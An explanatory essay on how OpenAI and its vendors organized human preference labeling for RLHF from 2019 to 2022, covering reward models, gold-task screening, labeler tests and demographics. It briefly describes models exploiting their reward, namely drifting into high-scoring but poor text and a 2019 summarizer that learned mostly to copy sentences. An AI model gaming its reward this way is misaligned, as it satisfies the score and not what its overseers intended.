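# How human preference labeling for language models was organized, 2019 to 2022

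## What preference labels are and why laboratories needed people to make them

A preference label records one person's judgment that a text from a language model is better than the alternatives. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's laboratories paid people to make many such judgments, then trained their models to write more of what those people picked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, a model that answers requests. Labelers are the people paid to write, compare, rank or rate outputs. The laboratories hired some labelers themselves and found others through vendors, companies that supply labelers or finished labels.

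Finding, testing and training labelers takes time. What the labels were for, and which steps had to wait for them, determine whether that time delayed the research and whether automated researchers could have saved any of it. Automated researchers here means AI systems that can do a machine-learning researcher's work faster and in many copies.

### Predicting text and following a request

A language model assigns probabilities to text. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, the model takes the text so far, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and predicts the next token. It adds that token to the text and predicts again, repeating this until the passage is complete. The model learns to do this in pretraining, when a laboratory runs it over a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually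 came next, without regard to any user or request.

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example of the gap. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might continue with similar requests about the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. That is a reasonable guess at how a web page would continue, since the request could easily be one entry in a list, but it is useless as a reply to a parent. InstructGPT returned a sentence about people who went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

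Careful prompting closes part of the gap. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), users could coax GPT-3 into performing tasks with well-engineered prompts. But in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time when GPT-3's prompt had no worked examples, and still preferred them 71% of the time when it did. Labelers also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion, so greater size didn't close the gap either.

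The method itself began outside language, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. Four OpenAI projects then carried it over to text:

- In September 2019 Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using labels from the vendor Scale AI.
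- In September 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models, built like GPT-3, to summarize Reddit posts.
- In December 2021 Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web in a text-only browser and quoting what it found.
- In early 2022 Ouyang and colleagues published InstructGPT, which extended the method from single tasks to the broad mix of requests that OpenAI's customers typed in.

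### One turn of the loop

For WebGPT and InstructGPT, the human work began with demonstrations. A demonstration is an answer that a labeler writes for the model to imitate; for WebGPT, it also included the searching and quoting that led to the answer. Imitation gets a model started, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly different choice of word, and that it pushes the model to reproduce bad human writing along with the good. Nakano and colleagues add that imitation alone is unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it imitates. Lambert also notes, in *Lecture 8*, that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

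The loop itself runs on comparisons. The researchers give the model an input and have it write several outputs, and a labeler makes a comparison by deciding which is best. For example, Stiennon and colleagues reproduce a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who is about to take a girl to the beach. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and the question of what to bring. Another leaves out how they met but says that this is his first ever date, that he is cycling there, and that he is nervous. The labeler sees the post and both summaries and decides which summary is better.

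Next the researchers train a reward model to predict which output people will prefer. They copy a language model and replace its last layer so that it produces a single number for each output, called the reward, instead of predicting the next token.

The language model then trains against the reward model. It writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, for proximal policy optimization) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The purpose of the reward model is to let this stage run without labelers. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million outputs through it per training run. Their style tasks needed only 5,000 human comparisons, so the reward model scored 400 outputs for each human judgment. A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question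 and kept the one with the highest score.

Scoring needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only on the sort of text that labelers judged, and a language model under pressure to score well can drift into text that scores highly and reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a reduced reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the input, y is the output and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that output, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the model in training makes an output eight times as probable as the original model did, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1, so with β at 0.1 the output's score falls by about 0.21.

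The loop can then start again with fresh outputs from the improved model. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining on everything collected so far. A batch that uses the improved model's outputs cannot go out until labelers have returned an earlier batch and the researchers have trained on it.

### From comparisons to a number

The reward model learns from pairs. For each pair it assigns a reward to the output that the labeler picked and another to the output that the labeler rejected, and training reduces the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

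loss = −log σ( r(picked) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. If two summaries have rewards of 1.0 and 0.0, the difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will pick the first summary 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks the first summary and 1.31 if the labeler picks the second, and the correction to the rewards is nearly three times as strong in the second case. Equal rewards give a prediction of 50%, and a difference of 2.0 gives 88%.

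Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Because only the gap matters, rewards of 11.0 and 10.0 give the same 73%. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero point afterwards, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the Reddit posters' own summaries averaged 0.

The formula also allows for disagreement. If 73 of 100 labelers pick the first summary and 27 pick the second, the gap between the rewards that fits best is 1.0, and the training treats neither group as mistaken. The researchers in the 2017 work accounted for accidental errors separately. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious.

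The same scheme works for more than two options. In 2019 labelers chose the best of four, and the formula divided the probability among all four. With rewards of 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 and 0.0, the first option gets about 48%. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a labeler supplied many comparisons after reading the prompt once. Those 36 are less useful than 36 independent comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled such pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) after a single pass, so they had to process each labeler's ranking as one unit.

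### Why the judges had to be people

Some tasks have a right answer that a program can check, such as a sum or code that must pass a test. Lambert describes developers as using preferences when a task has no such answer, such as judging which poem is better or which explanation is clearer. Most requests to language models are of this second kind. In the InstructGPT data, writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests.

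Summarization did have a standard automatic score, ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. It gives credit for the right words in a false sentence and none for a good paraphrase, and critics had long complained that it tracked human judgment poorly. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with their reward model. The reward model predicted people's choices better, and people preferred summaries from models trained on its scores to summaries from models trained on ROUGE scores. People were the judges in both tests, so the result can't show that the summaries were good by some other standard, though nobody had another standard to offer.

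Human comparisons could work better than a hand-written formula even for a physical movement. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in less than an hour by making about 900 comparisons. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same movement, and it produced a much less elegant backflip.

Comparing texts took more human time than comparing the video clips in the 2017 experiments, so laboratories needed more people to do it. The clips lasted a second or two, a person judged a pair in three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. A labeler who compares summaries must first read the original text. The 2019 summarization models used 60,000 comparisons. If each took one minute, a round figure assumed for illustration, that makes 1,000 hours, or about half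 a year of full-time work for one researcher. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they hired labelers because they had "limited capacity to do comparisons".

Besides comparing outputs for training, the InstructGPT labelers wrote demonstrations. At the start they also wrote prompts, because few people sent instructions to a model that didn't follow them. Labelers then judged the finished models, again because no formula could do so adequately, and the main measure of InstructGPT's success was how often they preferred its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people for this work through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing platform. They acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of those labelers and the researchers who instructed them, rather than human values more broadly.

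### Hours of work and calendar time

Forty people can finish 1,000 hours of labeling in a week by working 25 hours each. But if the vendor's lawyers need three weeks to get the contract signed, the laboratory has to wait three weeks however many labelers it plans to hire.

The first quantity is hours of work, which can be divided among more people. The second is calendar time, the days or months between a project's start and finish. A project can take little of one and a lot of the other. Delays can also continue after a contract is signed. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data in which the buyer and vendor settle the detailed instructions only after signing, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the goals are still changing. He is describing the trade as it stood by 2026, so his account doesn't establish the timing of the earlier projects, but it shows how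 weeks can pass without anyone working long hours.

Only some waits delay the result. Suppose the contract takes three weeks, teaching the labelers takes one and labeling takes one, while the researchers take four weeks to write the training code. Training can start after five weeks. Contract, teaching and labeling form the critical path, the sequence of steps that determines the finishing date, and the code has a week to spare. A faster programmer would therefore not bring the start forward, but using eighty labelers instead of forty would save half a week. If the lawyers finished in one week instead of three, training would start only one week earlier, because the labels would be ready after three weeks but the code would still take four.

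## The first system: Scale AI labels for GPT-2 in 2019

For its first language project, OpenAI bought labels from Scale AI through a software interface. Ziegler and colleagues sent Scale a passage and four outputs from GPT-2, and Scale sent back a number from 0 to 3 identifying the output a labeler had picked. Scale found the labelers and tested them to decide whose choices counted. The researchers controlled the result mainly through how they described the task.

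### Instructions and examples

In one style task, the labeler picked the happiest continuation of a book excerpt, and in the other, the most vividly descriptive one. The remaining two tasks involved summaries of Reddit posts and news articles.

The researchers wrote very short instructions. In about 70 words on happy continuations, they asked labelers to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and never to choose sexually explicit or offensive text, however cheerful. In about 60 words on Reddit summaries, they said that a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that isn't in the post. For news, they added that quotations must match the article word for word, but they gave no instruction about copying.

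The researchers acknowledge that the written instructions don't completely define the task. For instance, the instructions don't settle whether a missing point is worse than a clumsy sentence. A labeler could only learn that by seeing which summaries the researchers had preferred in the roughly 50 to 100 comparisons they labeled themselves and also sent to Scale.

### Gold tasks as a filter

Scale first taught the task to a few labelers it already trusted. They labeled a large set of outputs from the original GPT-2, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed. These became gold tasks, items with an accepted answer that a vendor can use to test other labelers.

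Scale then mixed the gold tasks into the work it gave to freelance labelers. It kept a running estimate of each labeler's reliability, adjusted the mix of gold tasks and real work partly by that estimate, and removed labelers who did badly. It also changed its checks over time, and sometimes compared labelers' choices with a small number made by the researchers.

A few gold tasks are enough to identify a labeler who clicks at random. Suppose the pass mark is seven out of ten (an invented figure, since Ziegler and colleagues don't give the real one). With four options, a random clicker gets each task right 25% of the time and passes about once in 285 attempts. A careful labeler who gives the accepted answer 85% of the time passes in 95% of attempts.

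*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for gold tasks in preference labeling. The answer must be nearly certain, because if careful annotators split evenly on an item, nobody can tell a careful choice from a random one. The item must also look like ordinary work, so that annotators treat it the same way.

Scale met the first requirement by keeping only the items on which trusted labelers agreed, but this also made the gold tasks easier than the actual labeling. Much of that labeling involved choosing among four similar outputs from one model, and even two of the researchers made the same choice only about 60% of the time. A labeler could therefore do well on the gold tasks and still be unreliable on much of the training data.

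Testing also took labor that the published totals leave out, because Ziegler and colleagues count only the labels they used, not answers to gold tasks or the work of people Scale removed. They say that in a short training run this extra labeling could easily exceed the labeling the run needed, although Scale could spread it across later tasks by keeping good labelers. In their longer runs, the extra labeling was modest.

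### How the gold tasks became recognizable

At the start of training, freelancers could not tell gold tasks from ordinary ones because the same model had written both. That changed when the researchers collected labels online, sending out new outputs as the model trained. This kept the reward model trained on the model's current writing.

The system followed a schedule for the number of labels it needed before the model wrote its nth output:

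labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N is the final total, and 2,000,000 is the number of outputs in a full run. Halfway through a run, the last bracket equals 0.75, so three-quarters of the labels to be collected during training were due by then. Training paused if labels fell behind schedule. The system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

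The real tasks therefore changed as the model did, week by week or hour by hour, while the gold tasks still came from the original GPT-2. In one book excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model's continuations include a request to speak to the police officer. After training for happiness, the model writes that the constable smiles and waves them in, "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales". A freelancer who had seen hundreds of such cheerful continuations could guess that four flat ones came from the original model, answer that task carefully, and rush through the rest.

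Ziegler and colleagues report that the two kinds of item became distinguishable, but they offer no evidence that any freelancer took advantage of this. A later experiment by Liu and colleagues, with 90 people recruited through the study-participant site Prolific, suggests that the risk was real. Some of the gold tasks looked like ordinary comparisons, while others were obvious because they contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Liu and colleagues compared people who got every gold task right with those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on ordinary comparisons when the gold tasks were disguised, so the obvious tasks were worse at separating careful people from careless ones. Scale's gold tasks were never that obvious, so the damage in 2019 was probably smaller.

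Workers can also identify gold tasks when they repeat. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help (2021)* describes workers who recognized and flagged repeated questions from a small pool. It also cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold tasks should be about the square root of the number of labels a person provides, or 30 for someone who provides 900. Scale had a large pool, which would have reduced repetition. It would have needed new gold tasks from the changing model to fix the drift, with trusted labelers agreeing on new answers each time.

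### From ratings to a choice among four

In an earlier version of the system, labelers rated each output from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, since it shows how much better one output is than another. Ziegler and colleagues dropped this method because they found it hard to tell from the ratings which labelers were doing good work.

Two good labelers might rank the same outputs in the same order but use different parts of the scale, one giving 4, 5 and 6 where the other gave 7, 8 and 9. Checking their scores meant first converting them to a common scale, and the conversion was noisy. Ratings also bunched together. If most careful ratings were 7 or 8, a labeler could enter 7 or 8 for everything and look accurate enough to pass the filter. As the model improved, labelers got used to better outputs and could give the same text a lower score late in training than at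 the start.

When labelers choose among four options, they don't need a rating scale, and someone who clicks at random can be expected to be right 25% of the time. The researchers used artificial tasks to test how much information is lost without numerical scores, and found comparisons almost as useful.

Other research gives this decision partial support. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score? (2014)* found, across a variety of tasks, that individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. But Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found little difference in agreement when university students judged machine translations. Chance-corrected agreement, on which random choice scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, was 0.23 among the sixteen students who rated translations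 from 1 to 5 and 0.24 among the fourteen who chose between pairs. Adjusting for each student's habits raised the figure for ratings to 0.28, and a reward model trained on the adjusted ratings did better than one trained on the pairs.

Kreutzer and colleagues could make that adjustment more easily because their students all judged one fixed set of translations. In OpenAI's project, the outputs changed throughout training, and freelancers had a reason to game the filter. Ratings may be as informative as comparisons in a study like the one with students, but still be a poor way to check the work of a changing group of freelancers.

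### The style tasks worked

Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original GPT-2 on 88% of excerpts for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Each figure is based on 1,024 excerpts, with three labelers voting on every excerpt. Using four times as many comparisons did not clearly improve the results, and neither did online collection.

The researchers also trained a model to write happy stories without new human labels, using a program that had learned to recognize positive Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred stories from the model trained on their own comparisons 77% of the time. Happy stories apparently differ enough from positive product reviews to make new human labels worth buying.

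In 2023, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face rebuilt this part of the system from OpenAI's published code. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports that they matched the original learning curves on the style tasks very closely, even though they had to replace some of the text data, which OpenAI had partly lost.

The labels behind these results contained many mistakes, but random mistakes do limited harm to a reward model. Suppose careful labelers would pick one of four outputs 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. If half of all choices were random clicks, the first output would still be chosen 47.5% of the time and the others 17.5% each. The reward model would learn the same order with a smaller gap. Mistakes that most labelers share can do more harm because they can change the order.

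### The summaries that copied

The models trained on the 60,000 summary comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the text they were summarizing. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. One article was about a solar-powered plane stranded in China by bad weather. The human-written summary describes the plane's goal and predicament in two new sentences. The trained model's summary consists of sentences from the article, including one about an overnight stop that had stretched to two and a half weeks.

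Labelers preferred the trained model's copied text to the human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, they slightly preferred an even simpler method, which was to use the first three sentences of the text as the summary. This method required no human labels, and labelers chose it over the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and by 60% to 40% on news.

The models copied selectively. On Reddit posts, the trained model began its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues don't attribute this to the labels, because the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

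Copying had one real advantage, which was that it kept the summaries true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the text supported everything in it:

| Model | Accurate on Reddit posts | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on 60,000 comparisons | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
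| Trained on both | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The model trained on both wrote more of its own sentences but often got the facts wrong, for example by swapping people's names. Most labelers preferred the copying model, and the summaries they picked were usually more truthful.

The copying result comes from few training runs, because each run needed fresh human labels and the researchers could not afford many runs. In Hugging Face's later attempt at the summarization task, the reward rose, but the model overfitted and did not learn to copy selectively in the same way. Details of the training, and not only the labels, may therefore have contributed to the copying.

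### Two explanations for the copying

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. In the first, labelers followed their instructions, which asked them to penalize invented information but did not ask them to penalize copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences, and these were true. Labelers picked them for that reason, so the reward model scored copying higher and the language model copied more.

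But that doesn't explain why labelers also rejected the human-written summaries. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post published with the paper, the researchers say they disagreed with the labelers, finding these summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that labelers wanted to work fast. Labelers had to check each statement in a paraphrase against the source, but they could spot a copied sentence at a glance, so they could work quickly by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

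The researchers inferred this rule from the pattern of choices, without watching anyone use it. Some of them revisited the question in 2020 with labelers they supervised much more closely, and the new evidence weakens the explanation as it applies to news. Stiennon and colleagues report that the new labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. From 143 of these judgments, the researchers picked the 20 that most strongly favored the opening sentences. In 13, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article.

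The labelers preferred the articles' opening sentences to the human-written summaries because the summaries were highlights from news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline, and the labelers had no headline. The opening sentences were also about 50% longer, which raised their scores, but they kept a small lead after Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably.

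On Reddit posts, by contrast, labelers in 2019 preferred the first three sentences of a post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but labelers in 2020 rated simple copying poorly. The researchers had filtered out many weaker posts and summaries by then, which may explain part of the change. Still, such a large reversal is consistent with many of the 2019 labelers taking a shortcut on Reddit posts.

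### How the shortcut escaped notice

Gold tasks were badly suited to catching labelers who favored copied sentences. Only about 4% of sentences in the original GPT-2's Reddit summaries and 8% in its news summaries were copied from the source, so few gold tasks can have put a copy beside a good paraphrase. When a gold task did include a copy, it was probably the right answer, since most of the sentences the model wrote itself led to false summaries. A labeler who always chose copies could therefore have passed. If the trusted labelers also favored copies, other labelers would have been marked correct for doing the same.

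Ambiguity made other checks harder. Honest labelers can disagree about whether an accurate summary that omits the main point is better than a complete one with bad grammar, so an unusual choice is weak evidence of carelessness. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe a problem with a summary instead. People who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each fault is real.

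Online training needed each label soon after the model had written the output, typically within about 30 minutes according to OpenAI. To work that fast, Scale had to change its usual quality checks and judge labelers while their answers were already being used in training. By the time it identified a poor labeler, the reward model might have learned from that person's choices. Researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. The time pressure also affected experiments that didn't need fast labels, because the researchers had expected online collection to be crucial and used the fast service for everything.

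The interface also gave labelers no way to raise an alarm. One night a programming error reversed both the reward for happy continuations and the penalty that normally kept the text readable. Labelers had followed their instructions to reject sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished. They later wrote that a cord like the one Toyota factory workers can pull to stop the production line would have let any labeler halt the run.

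Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality limited their experiments and that online collection had lowered it. But labeling only the original model's outputs gave worse results. With 60,000 labels each, the summarization model trained on fresh outputs beat the one trained only on the original model's outputs by 64% to 36% on Reddit and 65% to 35% on news. They therefore planned to switch to large batches, which Stiennon and colleagues used in 2020, so that there would be time to check the labelers' work before training a model on it.

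## How OpenAI recruited and screened its own labelers, 2020 to 2022

Large batches gave OpenAI's researchers time to check labels, but labelers still had to be screened. Scale AI did this in 2019. From 2020 the researchers did it themselves, by comparing each candidate's answers with their own. Scale continued to supply labelers, alongside other vendors and the freelancing platform Upwork.

This put more of the work on the researchers, who had to do each task themselves and decide what counted as a good answer before they could test anyone on it.

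### Summarization: a paid trial

Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same and talked through the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge.

New labelers started with a paid trial on a shared set of summaries. After some of the comparisons, they saw which summary the researchers had picked and why, so the trial also trained them. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough on which of two summaries was better, but they did not publish either threshold. Speed mattered because OpenAI paid by the hour rather than per comparison.

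Unlike Scale's gold tasks, this trial could catch a labeler who always chose copied sentences, because whenever the researchers preferred a paraphrase, that labeler would have disagreed with them.

The researchers kept selecting labelers after the trial and fired those who did worst. Leaving out the labels of people who agreed with the researchers less often did not improve the reward model. But those people had all passed the trial, and the researchers report no model trained on the labels of people who failed it. The result therefore suggests that a trial needn't be very strict, but not that a laboratory could do without one.

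### WebGPT: ten freelancers, then a vendor

WebGPT's labelers had a harder job, since even comparing two answers meant checking whether the quoted sources supported each claim. Nakano and colleagues started with 10 freelancers from Upwork, who supplied about 25% of the data, then brought in 46 people through the vendor Surge AI, who supplied about 75%.

Candidates completed a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The labelers usually had at least an undergraduate degree, which Nakano and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the tasks.

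The total of 56 people overstates the size of the workforce. Five of them provided about half the data, or 10% each on average, while the other 51 averaged about 1% each. The researchers sent three job-satisfaction surveys during the project to everyone who had finished at least 32 tasks, and got 41 responses in all, about 14 per survey. Some people may not have replied, but the figure is consistent with a small regular team and many others who did a little work and left.

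The number of recruits is therefore a poor guide to output for a project in a hurry. Fifty more people like the 51 would have added about as much data as the five most productive had already produced. Losing one of those five could have reduced the project's supply of data by a tenth.

### InstructGPT: four tests

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 labelers. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), an article on Scale's website about a talk by Long Ouyang, describes a mix of freelancers OpenAI hired itself and labelers Scale recruited, none of them programmers. The researchers kept the team small because it was easier to stay in close contact with a few full-time workers.

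The researchers also needed a new kind of test, because customers could ask the model for anything and some of their prompts were sexual, violent or political. They wanted labelers who would notice harmful text and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so they judged candidates on four things.

Candidates had to flag sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, in a set of prompts and outputs that the researchers had also labeled. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels. How hard it was to reach 75% depends on the share of sensitive texts, which Ouyang and colleagues don't report. A candidate who flagged nothing would pass if 80% of the texts were harmless, but fail if only half were.

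Candidates also ranked several outputs for the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the cutoff was again 75% agreement with the researchers. This was a high bar, since two researchers on the summarization project had agreed with each other only 73% of the time when choosing between the same two summaries. Luck would also have affected who passed. If the test had contained 50 separate pairs of outputs, a number chosen here for illustration, a candidate who agreed with the researchers on 80% of pairs in the long run would still have scored below 75% on about one attempt in five.

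In the third test, candidates wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the cutoff was an average of 6. Someone can recognize an offensive answer without being able to write a tactful one, and these labelers would have to do both. This test was probably the slowest to mark because a researcher had to read every answer, whereas a program can compare a candidate's flags and rankings with the researchers' labels.

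Finally, candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" The researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive text about many different groups. They write that for legal reasons they could not hire by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates about this ability instead. Testing it properly would have required an answer key for each group, which the researchers would have struggled to write for groups they knew little about. But with self-reporting, a confident candidate can list more groups than a modest one who knows more.

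The researchers made the final choice by judgment, looking at anonymized results, and they treated the numerical cutoffs as soft. The following invented candidate shows what that could mean in practice:

| Test | Soft cutoff | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | 75% agreement with researchers | 41 of 50 texts, or 82% |
| Ranking outputs | 75% agreement with researchers | 44 of 60 pairs, or 73% |
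| Answering sensitive prompts | Average of 6 out of 7 | 7, 6, 6, 7 and 5, an average of 6.2 |
| Self-report | None | Philippine politics, Catholicism, insults aimed at gay people |

Under a strict 75% cutoff, the researchers would have to reject this candidate over a single pair, since 75% of 60 is 45. With a soft cutoff, they could hire the candidate if nobody else on the team knew Philippine politics. They could also turn down someone with slightly better scores who listed only topics the team already covered.

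Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that these tests serve conflicting aims. He thinks InstructGPT's labelers were meant to apply the researchers' own judgment to cases the researchers had no time for, and the ranking test selects people who can do that. He argues that the tests about sensitive speech don't fit this aim, because they rely on the labelers' own knowledge. This objection applies better to the self-report than to the flagging test, which the researchers scored against their own labels. But the self-report makes sense if the researchers wanted their model to respect sensitivities they couldn't recognize themselves.

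Still, the flagging test conflicted with the self-report. A candidate who flagged an insult that the researchers had missed would lose marks on the test for the knowledge that the self-report was meant to find.

### Did the screening matter?

Ouyang and colleagues ran two relevant experiments, although they designed both to test whether InstructGPT's outputs appealed only to the labelers who had trained it.

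OpenAI hired a separate group of labelers through the same channels as the screened group, but gave them no screening test and used none of their labels for training. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened labelers did. They also agreed with each other more often, on 77.3% of comparisons (reported margin of error 1.3 points) against 72.6% (1.5 points) for the screened group. The 4.7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

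Labelers who share a bad shortcut can agree with each other very well without being accurate, so the higher agreement among held-out labelers doesn't show that the screening was useless or harmful. The two groups may also have faced comparisons of different difficulty. Held-out labelers judged finished models, and many GPT-3 outputs were plainly worse than InstructGPT's, while screened labelers also ranked similar outputs from one model to produce training data. Difficulty can easily produce a gap of this size. On the summarization project, agreement between a labeler and a researcher on two summaries ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often the held-out labelers agreed with the researchers, which would be a more useful figure.

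OpenAI did not train a model on labels from unscreened people. The experiment shows that unscreened people liked the finished model, but it does not show that their labels could have helped produce one as good.

The other experiment used only the labelers who had produced the training data. The researchers divided them into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices between two outputs by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the group left out. Guessing would give 50%, so the models' advantage over guessing was about seven-eighths as large for the labelers left out.

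This is good evidence that the reward models had mainly learned tastes the labelers shared, not personal quirks. It also means that a laboratory that loses a labeler halfway through a project can hire a similar one and keep the earlier data. But all five groups had passed the same screening, so we can't tell from the experiment what would have happened without screening.

Both experiments also averaged over ordinary customer prompts, while three of the four screening tests were about sensitive content. Ouyang and colleagues found sexual, violent or denigrating outputs too rare on these prompts to measure differences between models. If 3% of comparisons involved sensitive text and unscreened labelers made the wrong choice on a third of those, their overall results would move by one percentage point, less than the margin of error. A fair comparison would have given screened and unscreened labelers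 the same few hundred sensitive prompts.

Later work suggests that the choice of labelers can matter a great deal on such prompts. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent labelers from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They filtered labelers by consistency rather than agreement with researchers, so this does not measure the effect of OpenAI's tests. Still, the result makes it risky to assume from the held-out experiment that OpenAI could have skipped those tests. The case for skipping them is better for ordinary requests, since unscreened labelers at least reached the same verdict on the finished models.

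### Who the labelers were

OpenAI's researchers sent voluntary, anonymous surveys to the labelers on two of the projects. Twenty-one people replied from summarization and 19 from InstructGPT:

| | Summarization, 21 replies | InstructGPT, 19 replies |
|---|---|---|
| American | 45% | 17% |
| Filipino | 30% | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 0% | 22% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| White | 43% | 32% |
| Southeast Asian | 24% | 53% |
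| Undergraduate degree or higher | 85% | 89% |

Both groups were well educated and fairly young. About three-quarters of the InstructGPT respondents were under 35, and none was 65 or older. In the summarization survey, nobody was 60 or older.

These percentages come from the 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 labelers who replied to the survey, so each person accounts for about five percentage points. The 5% shares for Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean labelers each represent one person. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so the 53% who identified as Southeast Asian probably include some of the Bangladeshi labelers.

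### The objection that too few people decided

A small group of labelers could pass on their own preferences to a model that many others use. For WebGPT, five people supplied half the data. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, examined 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. They found that almost all relied on hired labelers, and that the field often assumed, without good reason, that people's preferences were stable and universal.

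One way to look for such an effect is to give the models opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared nine models' answers to American poll questions with those of different groups of people. The answers from OpenAI's instruction-following models were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people than to those of other groups. According to the study, this is consistent with the labelers described in the InstructGPT paper.

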